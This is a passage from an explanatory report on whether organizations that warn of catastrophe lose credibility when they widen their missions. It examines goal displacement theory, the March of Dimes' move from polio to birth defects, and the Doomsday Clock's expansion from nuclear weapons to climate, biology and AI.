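# How organizations that warn of catastrophe widen their missions, and what it does to their credibility

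## What warning organizations are and what it means to widen a remit

A group of Manhattan Project scientists started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to warn of nuclear annihilation. In January 2007 the Bulletin moved its Doomsday Clock from seven minutes to midnight to five. The spread of nuclear weapons was still the main reason, but Brumfiel reported in *Doomsday draws two minutes closer* (2007) that climate change had contributed to the move for the first time.

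Other expert bodies have widened their missions in similar ways. Doctors who organized against nuclear war took up pollution and climate change, and groups that formed over the risk of losing control of advanced AI have taken up child protection and jobs. Little research directly examines whether people who believed an organization about one danger still believe it once it warns of several, or how far the answer depends on who is listening. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, mainly organizational sociology, experiments on trust in scientists, and the history of scientists' political groups.

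### What counts as a warning organization

A warning organization is a body whose main public role is to tell others, based on its expertise, that a serious harm is coming. If people stop believing it, it has none of the powers or results that other organizations can fall back on. A membership movement can hold large protests or take votes from a politician, whether or not anybody regards its members as experts. A service charity such as a food bank can point to the people it fed last year, and a regulator can fine a company or close a plant.

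A warning organization also stands outside the institutions it wants to influence. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), which examines why governments heed or ignore warnings of war, separates "outside-in" warnings by non-governmental organizations (NGOs) and the news media from "inside-up" warnings by intelligence analysts and diplomats. In practice, the line between warning organizations and membership groups is blurry. Amnesty International has a mass membership and also warns of coming atrocities. Another chapter of the same book, *Outside-In Warnings* (2019), studies it alongside Human Rights Watch and the International Crisis Group, a think tank on war that its president describes as having a single task. Evidence about membership groups and charities is therefore useful for comparison, but those bodies could survive a loss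 of belief better than an organization that only warns.

Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011), in *Worse, Not Better?*, a paper on conflict prevention in the European Union, thought it mattered whether warning was an organization's main job or a sideline. A relief agency needs the host government's permission to work, so it is careful about warnings that might offend that government. Some NGOs earn money from services that are most in demand when a conflict escalates, which gives them a reason to see escalation. NGOs whose primary activity is warning seemed to Brante and colleagues to have fewer such conflicts of interest and to know policy-making better, but to have less local knowledge. They based this judgement on interviews and case studies and did not measure the effect. They were also considering organizations that combine warning with other activities, whereas widening a remit means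 warning about more kinds of harm. Still, a new harm often brings a new funder or partner, which can create the same conflicts of interest.

### Why credibility is the main asset

Credibility is an audience's readiness to believe a source. It depends on whether the audience thinks the source knows its subject (perceived competence) and would tell the truth about it (perceived honesty). Credibility differs from accuracy, since people can believe a source that is wrong, and from persuasion. *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?* (Andrews, Walter and Atad, 2025) reports two experiments, run because the old assumption that credible sources persuade looks doubtful on polarized topics.

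A body that cannot compel anyone depends on being believed, and its audience usually has to decide whether to believe it without checking the evidence. Officials may lack the time or ability to judge the evidence, as Brante and colleagues note, and they are wary of people who might be manipulating them for political reasons, so they judge the source. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) identifies the six factors that best explained whether warnings of war persuaded. One was the engagement of a small group of highly capable and credible outside warners. The other five included how hard the case was to diagnose and how many other issues were competing for attention, so a government can ignore a warning even from a body it fully believes.

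Warning organizations have difficulty earning belief in the ordinary way, through a record of being right. Nobody can measure the accuracy of a forecast until afterwards, and if people heed the warning and the harm never comes, the success looks like a false alarm. Even a long period without a rare catastrophe can be weak evidence about its risk. Suppose an organization puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year and is exactly right. The chance of fifty years without a war is then 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. If the true risk is a tenth of that, the chance is about 95%. Fifty years without a war therefore favour the lower estimate by odds of only about 1.6 to 1, too little to move anyone who held either view firmly.

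Warning more often does not help either. Repeated alarms produce the "cry wolf" problem, while a body that seldom warns never builds a track record. Even where a record exists, the audience may not consult it. According to Brante and colleagues, the European Union in 2011 kept no record of NGOs' past performance that would show which of them deserved to be believed.

Audiences mostly rely on credentials and reputation in place of a track record. In its 2007 announcement, *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes*, the Bulletin said its board had consulted sponsors who included 18 Nobel laureates. But a Nobel Prize recognizes achievement in one field, and an organization that widens its remit asks audiences to trust the same people to vouch for its warnings in another.

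### Competence, honesty and the different audiences

Susan Fiske and Cydney Dupree, in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences* (2014), argue that people quickly decide whether a communicator is on their side, which governs how far they trust the communicator's motives, and then whether the communicator is able to act on those motives. Some scholars divide credibility more finely. *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science*, for instance, follows Aristotle in treating goodwill as separate from expertise and trustworthiness. Two parts are enough here, because widening a remit can raise two separate doubts. An audience may wonder what nuclear physicists know about the climate, and why they have taken an interest in it now. Some people have the second doubt about scientists in general. *They never appear on TV and if they have, I might have missed that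 moment* (2025) asked people in South Africa and Germany what makes a publicly visible scientist trustworthy, and several respondents volunteered that such scientists push government agendas.

Doubts about an organization's competence may apply to only some of the claims in its warning. Meyer and colleagues point out that a warning can contain, in varying proportions, a claim to knowledge (this is happening), a claim to relevance (it matters to you) and a claim about action (do this). An organization may be able to establish that a new harm exists without knowing what a ministry should do about it. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) advises organizations in that position to stick to high-quality reporting, since recommendations they cannot back up would damage their credibility. By this reasoning, an organization that widens its remit only to describe a new harm should lose less credibility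 than one that also recommends what to do about it.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, shows how one act can divide an audience, though the act was a political endorsement rather than a widened remit. Zhang recruited 4,260 people in the United States and showed half of them a message about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 election. The rest read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then asked separately how far they trusted *Nature* to be informed and to be unbiased. Among Trump supporters, trust that it was informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, trust that it was informed rose by only 0.11, and trust that it was unbiased did not clearly change.

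An endorsement is far more partisan than adding climate change to a list of dangers, so the effect sizes do not carry over to that case. But perceived competence fell further than perceived honesty, even though the participants had learned nothing to suggest that the journal knew less science and had just read a reminder of its prestige. Although competence and honesty are distinct parts of credibility, people do not keep them very separate when judging a source.

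The general public, officials, fellow experts and donors each judge a warning organization for their own purposes. Brante and colleagues observe that a partisan source can persuade officials who know its politics well enough to correct for the bias. That correction may be harder to make for an organization whose concerns have recently multiplied. Donors may even like breadth. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Pontikes 2012), a study of American software companies between 1990 and 2002, found that companies that described themselves with ambiguous labels appealed less to customers but more to independent venture capitalists, who saw the ambiguity as flexibility. A foundation that hopes to build a new field might well resemble those investors, and an official who wants to know whom to call about missiles might resemble the customers. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to ask which audience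 any claim about credibility refers to.

### Four forms of widening

An organization's remit is the set of harms it says it exists to address. Widening means adding harms to that remit, whether through a new programme, a new name, a merged index or a joint campaign. Writers on management more often speak of "mission drift" or "mission creep", but both phrases imply that the change is bad. *Anchors Aweigh*, a manuscript for the *Academy of Management Review*, objects that studies that mention drift imply it is undesirable, yet little is known about how it happens or what it does to organizations. This report uses "widening" because the word doesn't imply that the change is good or bad.

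- Succession: the organization takes up a new harm after the old one has gone or lost its relevance. The March of Dimes, an American health charity and so a comparison case, turned to birth defects once vaccines had brought polio under control.
- Addition: the organization keeps its first harm and opens work on another beside it, as Physicians for Social Responsibility did when it added environmental health to nuclear war.
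- Merging: the organization folds several harms into one message, as the Bulletin has done with its clock since 2007.
- Coalition: separate organizations keep their own specialities and campaign together, as the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club (both membership bodies) have done on jobs and the environment through the BlueGreen Alliance.

The form a wider remit takes should matter to credibility, because it determines how easily an audience can accept one warning and reject another. Someone who doubts the environmental work of a doctors' group can still accept its report on nuclear war. A merged index doesn't allow this, because it combines every threat into a single reading. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, defended the merger in Peace Policy by arguing that the clock answers one simple question, whether humanity is at greater risk than before. She also called it one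 of the organization's most controversial decisions and conceded that it confuses some people, since a nuclear exchange could destroy civilization in minutes and climate change works over decades. In a coalition, each partner keeps its own subject but is held partly responsible for the others' conduct. Succession carries the least risk to the original warning, because the organization no longer needs anyone to act on it.

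### Three possible outcomes

Diluted authority means that an audience believes the organization less, or consults it less, about the harm it first warned of. Evidence of this would be a fall in the same audience's ratings of its competence or honesty after the remit widened, or in how often officials seek its advice on that original subject. The evidence would also need to show that similar organizations that kept a narrow remit did not see the same fall. A drop in press coverage would not be enough, since editors may have turned to other subjects.

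An organization gains new allies when people with no previous stake in the harm it originally warned about contribute money, votes or expertise, and that support reaches the original cause. If a child-protection group appears beside an AI safety group at a press conference but doesn't mention loss of control, it isn't yet clear whether the AI safety group has gained an ally.

Backlash is active opposition that the widening itself provokes from people who were previously neutral or friendly. It includes public attacks that name the new harm, donors withdrawing over it, and avoidance. In Zhang's experiment, 37% of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s articles on vaccines and new COVID variants, but the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Those readers also trusted American scientists in general slightly less, so a backlash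 can hurt people who had no part in the decision.

One decision can lead to all three outcomes in different audiences, so averages can mislead. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that the well-known loss of trust among American conservatives has been accompanied by a gain among liberals. If something similar happened to a single organization, a poll of the whole public could show no change while half its audience was leaving.

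### Why cause is hard to establish

A finding that broad organizations have less credibility than narrow ones would not show that breadth lowered it, because organizations choose whether and when to widen. Many do so at a bad moment. Greller and Rodriguez, in *Strategic Adaptation in Fragile Nonprofit Organizations*, describe how nonprofits in hard times chase whatever funding is available and end up with mission creep. If an organization widens because it is already losing donors and readers, its later weakness will look like a result of widening, even though the weakness came first. Other organizations widen when they have a large gift and high public interest, and their later success will make widening look more beneficial than it was.

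Financial economists have met this problem with companies, for which they have far better data. Firms in several lines of business trade at lower values than comparable firms in one, and many took this as proof that diversification destroys value. In *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, Campa and Kedia (2002) objected that firms choose to diversify. In a 1999 version, they wrote that the characteristics that lead a firm to diversify might also lower its price. When they corrected for this with three statistical methods, the discount always shrank and sometimes became a premium. Villalonga (2004) cites findings that the diversifying firms had traded at a discount before they diversified. Researchers can look up a firm's stock market value from before it diversified, but hardly anyone records an organization's credibility in the years before it widens its remit.

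An organization's surroundings change as well. Kelly Moore's *Disrupting Science* (2007), a history of American scientists' activism between 1945 and 1975, contends that scientists' own political organizing helped to weaken their political authority, even as scientific knowledge came to count for more in public argument. But Moore also lists other causes from the same years, including the growth of regulation, the thalidomide disaster, fallout and pollution, and no one can rerun the period without the activists to see what difference they made. An experiment such as Zhang's avoids this problem because it randomly assigns who hears the news, but it measures one reaction to one message, while an organization's reputation builds up over decades. Histories cover those decades but cannot isolate the cause. The most useful cases are those in which something outside the organization's control forced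 or prevented the widening, or in which two similar organizations faced the same pressures and only one widened its remit.

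## Why organizations take on new harms

An American polio charity lost its main purpose in 1955 because of a vaccine it had funded, while the sociologist David Sills was already studying it. The charity's later history bears on an argument that began in Germany before the First World War, about whether organizations outlive their purposes because people still need them or because some people make their living from them.

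### How survival can replace a purpose

Robert Michels joined the German Social Democratic Party as a student and grew disillusioned with its leaders, who preached equality but, in his view, ran the party undemocratically. He traced the problem to size in *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*. Ten thousand members cannot meet to debate every decision, so they appoint delegates, who at first only carry out instructions. As the work gets more complicated, the delegates learn more than ordinary members about law, negotiation and running the party, which makes them hard to replace. Eventually the party pays them and politics becomes their profession.

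To show how much a party post could matter, Michels described a Berlin school that the party and the unions ran for future officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 found jobs in it straight after the course. The other 40 had to go back to manual labour, and Michels observed that such people tended to resent the party.

Michels was mainly interested in who rules an organization, but his theory also has implications for its goals, which Tolbert and Hiatt explain in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*. Leaders whose income depends on the organization's survival become reluctant to do anything that might get it banned or shunned, even when its stated purpose requires it. Sociologists call this goal displacement, meaning that survival replaces the organization's original purpose. The theory's other source is Max Weber, Michels's mentor. In what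 sociologists came to call the Weber-Michels model, a bureaucracy takes over from an inspiring founder, and the organization grows more conservative as it becomes established.

An organization's goals can also slip when nobody is trying to protect their own job. The encyclopedia entry *Voluntary Associations*, by Banton and Sills (Sills wrote the sociological half), partly blames procedures, which people come to treat as the point of their work after following them for long enough. For example, a warning organization might keep publishing an annual report because it always has, whether or not anybody acts on it.

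Goal displacement does not by itself predict that an organization will widen its mission. If work on the original subject still brings in enough money for salaries, leaders who care only about their jobs have good reason to stick to it. The theory is more useful for predicting which harms such leaders would add once the money ran short. They would choose harms that funders already want addressed and that they could work on without offending anyone powerful. The theory also assumes that the organization has members whom its leaders are supposed to serve. Many warning organizations have hardly any, so the board and the funders may be the only people who can object if the leaders stray.

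Tolbert and Hiatt describe exceptions to Michels's "iron law". The best known is the International Typographical Union, a printers' union that kept two rival parties going and changed its top officers fairly often. Officers earned little more than ordinary members, so they had less to lose by leaving office. Printers also worked odd hours and spent their free time together, and Tolbert and Hiatt concede that nobody can say how much each factor contributed. If pay is the main factor, a committee of professors who issue warnings in their spare time should find it easier to shut down than an institute with thirty salaried staff.

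### Finding a new purpose

Peter Blau offered a more generous account in 1955, after studying two government agencies. When the agencies met their goals, or events made those goals irrelevant, they adopted new ones instead of continuing their old routines. Blau called this the succession of goals. He thought success pushes an organization to find new goals because the organization still has to give its people something to work for and justify its existence.

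Few organizations ever achieve their goals outright, as Sills pointed out, and it is more common for the world to change around them. He compared four membership and service bodies to which this had happened:

- The Woman's Christian Temperance Union campaigned for abstinence. When middle-class Americans came to accept drinking, it turned to condemning the middle class. It stayed the same size but lost its higher-status members.
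- The Townsend Organization wanted national pensions for the old as a cure for the Depression. When the Depression ended, it took to providing recreation for the elderly and supported itself by retail sales, and its membership fell sharply.
- The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) shifted from evangelism towards sport and social activities, and opened its doors to women and non-Protestants.
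- The American National Red Cross added public health work and a blood donor programme after the world wars, and grew.

All four organizations took up new purposes and only two prospered, so a change of purpose does not by itself determine whether an organization prospers. Their motives are also hard to sort. Selling goods to keep the office open is a very clear case of goal displacement, while blood donation plainly met a need. Yet the Red Cross also had a structure and an income too large for disaster relief alone, and finding work for existing staff is the motive Michels would have suspected. Sills warned that his evidence was too fragmentary to show when organizations adapt and when they don't.

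Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash (1966) tried to fit both accounts into a more general theory. In *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (2012), Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald recall that it began as her answer to an exam question in his seminar. The class had spent much of the term on the limits of the Weber-Michels model and on the other things that can happen to a movement organization, which may vanish, split, merge with a rival, or become more radical.

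Zald and Ash accepted that organizations sometimes decay as Michels described, but denied that they inevitably grow more conservative or preoccupied with survival. The outcome depends on changes in public sentiment, relations with other organizations in the same movement, and whether the organization succeeds or fails. On this account, much of the cause lies outside the organization. A group whose subject drops out of the news will lose supporters however selfless its staff are, and it may then have to choose between shrinking and finding another subject. Because the theory allows for so many outcomes, a single case can hardly refute it, whereas one democratic printers' union was enough to cast doubt on Michels's iron law.

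### The March of Dimes

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, is only a comparison case, but its change of purpose is unusually well documented. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reconstructs that change from the charity's own archives. President Franklin Roosevelt created the foundation in 1938 to fight polio, and his former law partner Basil O'Connor led it for more than thirty years. Its 3,100 county chapters collected tens of millions of dollars in small donations, which paid for patient care and research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine.

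O'Connor saw the problem coming as soon as Salk began developing the vaccine in 1951. He compared himself to the head of General Motors about to learn that his car was obsolete, and invited a former Red Cross colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. Glasser joined in 1953 and brought in two research groups in 1954. Gallup polled 2,000 people across the country on what they knew about the foundation, which other health problems they thought important and how far they might support work on them. It also surveyed the foundation's volunteers. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it. The results suggested that the foundation was the strongest voluntary health organization in the country and could probably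 expand into other diseases if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers.

Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new programme. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, because the charity depended on small gifts. He found 16 neglected areas, among them birth defects, alcoholism and juvenile delinquency, and cut them to a short list after the vaccine's success in April 1955. In November 1956 the leaders met in the Bahamas to choose. They turned down geriatrics, which Glasser considered a huge public health concern, partly because O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have had little to do. They chose arthritis and birth defects, both of which crippled children, as polio had. The foundation's medical director also believed that a virus might cause arthritis,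 in which case the foundation's virus research would be useful there too.

In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the charity would become the National Foundation, a "flexible force" able to take on new health problems as they arose. It would continue its work on polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system.

The Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation was displeased. It had earlier proposed a merger, which its own chapters blocked, and had then asked O'Connor to stay out of arthritis for a year. He replied that diseases were not the property of organizations. Time's *Medicine* column remarked on the "strange spectacle" of two well-meaning foundations fighting over the right to help the sick. Some of the arthritis charity's representatives later told the press that O'Connor's foundation would not cooperate with other agencies.

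Money was a bigger worry. Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and kept falling for a decade after the vaccine. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. O'Connor ended the foundation's aid to polio patients in 1960 and merged chapters to save money, and many volunteers left. In 1964 he handed the arthritis programme to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation, whose new president came from his staff. With polio also under control, the foundation's remaining focus was birth defects. The 1965 campaign, the first with the narrower mission, brought the first rise in public contributions in ten years.

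### Did the wider mission drive donors away?

The usual lesson from this story is that the foundation lost its supporters by becoming too broad and won them back by narrowing. Baghdady and Maddock draw a similar lesson, advising that a new mission should be as focused and easy to understand as the old one.

The dates only partly fit this lesson. When the foundation widened its mission in 1958, its revenue was $35 million, already about 45% below the 1954 peak in contributions. That was a fall of roughly 14% a year while the public still knew it as the polio charity. O'Connor's explanation was that people identified the March of Dimes with polio, so its income declined along with the disease. Showing that widening did further damage would require evidence that donations fell faster after 1958 than before, and Baghdady and Maddock do not make that comparison. Starting from the 1954 peak also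 makes the earlier decline look steeper, since the vaccine's national field trial that year gave donors more reason to give than ever.

The insolvent chapters are even weaker evidence. Their debts came from caring for polio patients, which was the old mission. The volunteers who left in the early 1960s were reacting at least partly to the merging of chapters, and the foundation's falling income would have made mergers necessary whatever diseases it worked on.

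The recovery in 1965 is better evidence that a narrower mission raises donations, because it came so soon after the foundation gave up arthritis. But other changes might have raised donations even without a narrower mission. O'Connor had spent several years paying off the hospital debt. Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard score for newborn babies' health, had been touring the country to explain birth defects to a public that knew little about them, and the thalidomide disaster had put the subject in the newspapers. The foundation had also stepped up its publicity and begun training its volunteers. The recovery was also incomplete, since contributions did not regain their 1954 level until the 1980s, even before adjusting for inflation.

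The wider mission probably did hurt the foundation somewhat. According to Baghdady and Maddock, the public thought of arthritis as an inevitable part of old age and knew little about birth defects, which families tended to hide, and a "flexible force" was much harder to picture than a child in leg braces. The quarrel over arthritis is the one harm that clearly came from widening, since it could not have happened if the foundation had stayed out of the field. No one knows how much the foundation lost in donations because of these problems.

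Donations don't measure credibility. People stopped giving because they thought the foundation had beaten polio, and nothing in the record suggests that they stopped believing what it told them about the disease. The 1954 surveys didn't predict this because respondents answered questions about other diseases while polio was still frightening and the foundation was at its most popular. A warning organization that polls its supporters before it widens its mission could make the same mistake.

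Sills predicted in 1957 that the foundation would adjust successfully, and a decade later he wrote that events had proved him right. He was right if success means survival, but the foundation's survival is equally compatible with Michels's theory. Tolbert and Hiatt cite Sills's study as a model case of goals changing as a movement turns into a bureaucracy. They add that such studies imply, though seldom explicitly, that the leaders were probably looking after their own interests.

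### Telling the pressures apart

At least six different pressures can lead an organization to widen its remit, and several may act at once. They leave different traces.

| Pressure | What to expect if it mattered most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The search for a new harm begins when the old one is nearly solved | The old harm is as serious as ever |
| Fading public fear | Donations and press coverage fall first, while the danger remains | Interest was steady or rising when planning began |
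| Funders | An offer of money comes before the decision, and the work stops when the money does | The organization pays for the work itself, or carries on after losing donors over it |
| Values of staff and members | New recruits already care about the new harm and press reluctant leaders to take it up | Leaders announce the change and staff or members resist |
| Competition | The organization adds harms soon after its rivals do, or to set itself apart from them | It has no close rivals, or they have not changed |
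| Belief that the harms are linked | The organization argued for the link before it stood to gain, and adds only harms that the argument covers | The new harms share a funder or an audience but no common cause |

By these tests, the main pressure on the polio foundation was the expectation of success. O'Connor was looking for a new purpose by 1953, before donations had begun to fall, so fading support cannot have been the original motive. The chapters did not push for the change either, since many of them still saw themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation" after 1958. Belief in a link between polio and arthritis played some part, because one theory held that a virus caused arthritis, but the foundation chose among diseases mostly by what it was good at and what its donors would support.

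Greller and Rodriguez saw nonprofits widen their missions when money was scarce, but Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, expect plentiful money to have a similar effect. The timing of an expansion therefore reveals less than it seems to about why it happened. Organizations in the same movement draw on the same pool of sympathizers, and when money is plentiful they can add issues and tactics to attract more of it. Zald and McCarthy give the example of the American Civil Liberties Union, which once dealt only with First Amendment cases. An organization that expands this way starts to compete with new rivals, as the polio foundation did when it took on arthritis. When money is scarce, Zald and McCarthy expect open conflict between similar groups. They cite a dispute between the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its former legal arm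 over who could use the initials in fundraising. The two had been separate since 1957, but the dispute became bitter in the late 1970s, as funds for civil rights groups declined.

Sincere belief is the hardest motive to establish, because an organization that widens its mission for money will usually say that the harms are connected, and its staff may well come to believe it. An organization's willingness to give up work is better evidence than its statements. O'Connor handed arthritis to another charity once he thought a suitable one existed, which is hard to explain if he simply wanted to keep control of the subject. This isn't conclusive, because by 1964 his foundation had been short of money for years and the programme was expensive. The evidence would be stronger if an organization handed over a new subject because somebody else could do the work better, even though the subject was still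 attracting donors.

### A danger that does not end

O'Connor could say at a definite point that the job of fighting polio was largely done. No one can say that about preventing nuclear war while the weapons exist, so success can't be the reason an organization that warns of nuclear war widens its mission. If it does widen, one of the other pressures must be responsible.

Fading fear is the obvious possible reason, because the public can lose interest in a danger that still exists. Even polio showed signs of this. When an effective vaccine was available, few teenagers were asking for it, perhaps because they had never felt much at risk from a disease known as infantile paralysis. Mawdsley (2016) describes an offer of a signed photograph to any Elvis Presley fan club that could prove all its members had been vaccinated. Physicians' and scientists' groups faced the problem on a larger scale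 after the Cold War, when the public became less alarmed about nuclear war even though thousands of warheads remained.

Donors who left the polio foundation were responding sensibly to good news, but donors who drift away from a group that warns of nuclear war may simply be bored. The group can reasonably conclude that it needs a new way to hold their attention, such as adding a harm that people already worry about. Doing so takes staff and money from the original warning, which is still needed. Goal displacement is also harder to detect when the danger is permanent. The vaccine forced O'Connor to explain in public why his organization should continue to exist, while an organization whose danger never ends may go decades without having to do so.

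## The Doomsday Clock: one number for several threats

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists started as a mimeographed newsletter in December 1945. When it became a magazine in 1947, Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a Manhattan Project physicist, designed the cover. She considered using the symbol for uranium, but after listening to the scientists argue about the bomb, she drew a clock to suggest how little time was left. She set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it looked good to my eye". Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, tells the story in the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015).

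The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the hand in 1949, to three minutes to midnight, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He meant the clock to show basic changes in a danger that would last as long as the nuclear age, not every up and down of international politics. During the Cold War the hand came closest to midnight in 1953, at two minutes, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. It was farthest away in 1991, at 17 minutes, when they signed a treaty to cut their arsenals.

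### A broad magazine with a narrower clock

The magazine covered climate change decades before it became a factor in setting the clock. Kim (2020), in *Panic Time*, a profile of the Bulletin for the Columbia Journalism Review, traces this coverage back to November 1961, when the climatologist H. E. Landsberg wrote about deliberately altering the climate and warned that a mistake could be disastrous. In the early 1970s the magazine, then titled "Science and Public Affairs", ran articles on polar ice and on the loss of forests and farmland. In its first cover story on climate change, in February 1978, the meteorologist William Kellogg asked whether mankind was warming the Earth and answered with "an unqualified 'yes'".

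The clock had never been only about weapons. *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* lists efforts to help poor countries among the reasons for the move away from midnight in 1960. The gap between rich and poor nations was one reason for the move towards midnight in 1980, and repression of human rights was one reason for the move in 1981. In 1980 the editors wrote of a drift towards disaster "in almost all realms of social activity", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

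Most of these earlier reasons could be read as making nuclear war more or less likely, so midnight still meant nuclear war. In 1968, for example, the editors worried that wars in Asia and the Middle East might spread until somebody used nuclear weapons. Climate change was different because it could cause a catastrophe without a nuclear war.

### The 2007 decision

The directors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the clock's hand from seven minutes to midnight to five in January 2007. Brumfiel reported that they had also considered nanotechnology and bioterrorism before choosing climate change as the second threat. Their statement, *5 minutes to midnight* (2007), called the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire as those posed by nuclear weapons". The directors conceded that the effects might be less dramatic in the short term, but expected drastic harm to human habitats within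 three to four decades.

It is not entirely clear who made the decision. According to the statement, the Board of Directors made it in consultation with the Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent scientists. But Benedict later wrote that a panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, had been responsible for the clock since Rabinowitch's death in 1973. The announcement of the next move, in 2010, did credit that panel, as Physics Today's *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010) shows. The difference matters a little, because a charity's directors have to think about its income as well as its science.

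Nuclear weapons remained the priority in 2007. The statement ended with ten recommendations, all about nuclear weapons, materials or power. Only one mentioned climate change, as a reason to discuss building more nuclear power stations. Elsewhere in the text, the directors suggested ways to cut emissions, but they left these off the list.

The climate section also contained a serious error, or at least a very misleading sentence. The directors wrote that without action, temperatures would rise by 2.8°C by the end of the century, "causing a sea-level rise of about 80 ...". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the same statement called the most authoritative scientific group on the subject, was then projecting a rise of less than one metre by 2100. Melting ice sheets would take centuries or longer to raise the sea by 80 feet. Readers who noticed this would have had good reason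 to doubt the Bulletin's competence outside its original field.

Rachel Bronson defended the single measure in her Peace Policy essay for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. She wrote that the clock had always had two possible meanings: how close humanity was to nuclear annihilation, or how close it was to destroying itself with any technology it had made. In 1947 nobody had to choose between them, because only nuclear weapons could destroy humanity. By 2007 a choice was necessary, and the board chose the broader meaning.

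Her argument explains why a clock that covers every man-made catastrophe has to include climate change, but not why the Bulletin had to use a single clock. It could have kept the nuclear clock and started another for the climate.

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker gave the Associated Press a less flattering explanation, which The College Fix reprinted. He thought the clock's keepers had to "find a new source of doom" because global nuclear war had become so unlikely. That would make the change a case of goal displacement, but his explanation fits the record badly. The magazine was warning about the climate in 1978, when few people thought the threat of nuclear war was fading. The clock's hand would probably have moved in 2007 even if climate change had not been a factor. Daryl Kimball, who ran the Arms Control Association, told Brumfiel that the move was no surprise, because 2006 had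 been one of the worst years for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

But a belief that goes back to 1978 can't explain why the clock changed in 2007 either. Benedict had arrived from the MacArthur Foundation in 2005, and the economist Nicholas Stern's much-discussed report on the costs of climate change had come out three months before the announcement. New leadership, a fashionable subject and sincere conviction would all have encouraged the change, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

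### From two threats to four

After 2007 the Bulletin added dangers gradually, and it is hard to say when each one began to affect the clock's setting. The New York Review of Books dates the inclusion of bioterrorism and AI to 2015. Yet the Bulletin had already mentioned terrorists' interest in biological weapons when it moved the hand in 2002, and in 2017 it still described the threats from emerging technologies as limited for the time being.

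| Year | Time to midnight | Main dangers or developments the Bulletin named |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5 minutes | Nuclear weapons, climate change |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | Progress on both |
| 2012 | 5 minutes | Nuclear weapons, climate change, safety of nuclear power |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change, modernization of nuclear arsenals |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | Nuclear weapons, climate change, attacks on elections and on trusted information |
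| 2018 | 2 minutes | Mainly nuclear weapons, with climate change and misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear weapons and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats, AI and other technologies, made worse by disinformation |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | The same four areas, made worse by nationalistic autocracy |

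The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' latest statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), covers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. Its nuclear concerns include three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. On climate, it reports that atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 150% of its preindustrial level. The biological section warns about "mirror life", bacteria that scientists might build from mirror images of natural molecules and that could spread without the usual checks on growth. The statement also warns that AI might help somebody design a pathogen, that armed forces are adopting it, and that it can fill public debate with falsehoods.

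The 2026 statement makes four recommendations, compared with ten in 2007. There is one each on nuclear weapons, biology, renewable energy, and military AI, particularly in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The 2007 statement gave readers a detailed programme for reducing nuclear danger. The 2026 equivalent was two sentences and part of a third, although the Bulletin also published a separate and much fuller nuclear section.

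The Bulletin says it groups these dangers because humans created them and can therefore control them. That reason fits AI and engineered pathogens but not bird flu, which the board discussed at some length in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025). In 2026 the board said autocracy was not an existential threat in itself, but counted it because it makes other threats harder to reverse. Almost any large political problem could qualify on that basis. Some people want the list to grow further. *Why the Doomsday Clock still underestimates the risk of civilisational collapse* (2026), a column published two days after the latest move, objects that the clock leaves out many forces that could bring civilization down.

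### How the board sets the hand

Rabinowitch originally decided the time himself, after talking to scientists and officials in many countries. Today the Science and Security Board meets twice a year and consults colleagues and the Board of Sponsors. Its members look at figures such as the number and type of nuclear weapons, the concentration of carbon dioxide and the rate of sea-level rise. They also consider things that are harder to measure, such as whether governments are keeping their agreements. They have no formula for turning all this into minutes, and the Bulletin publishes no weights for the different threats. Benedict compared the process to the way a doctor studies test results, talks to the patient and the family, and then makes a judgement.

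Merging the threats into one number loses information even if every expert judgement behind it is correct. Suppose the board could measure exactly both the chance of a nuclear war each year and the chance that the year's events make a climate catastrophe unavoidable. The numbers in this example are invented.

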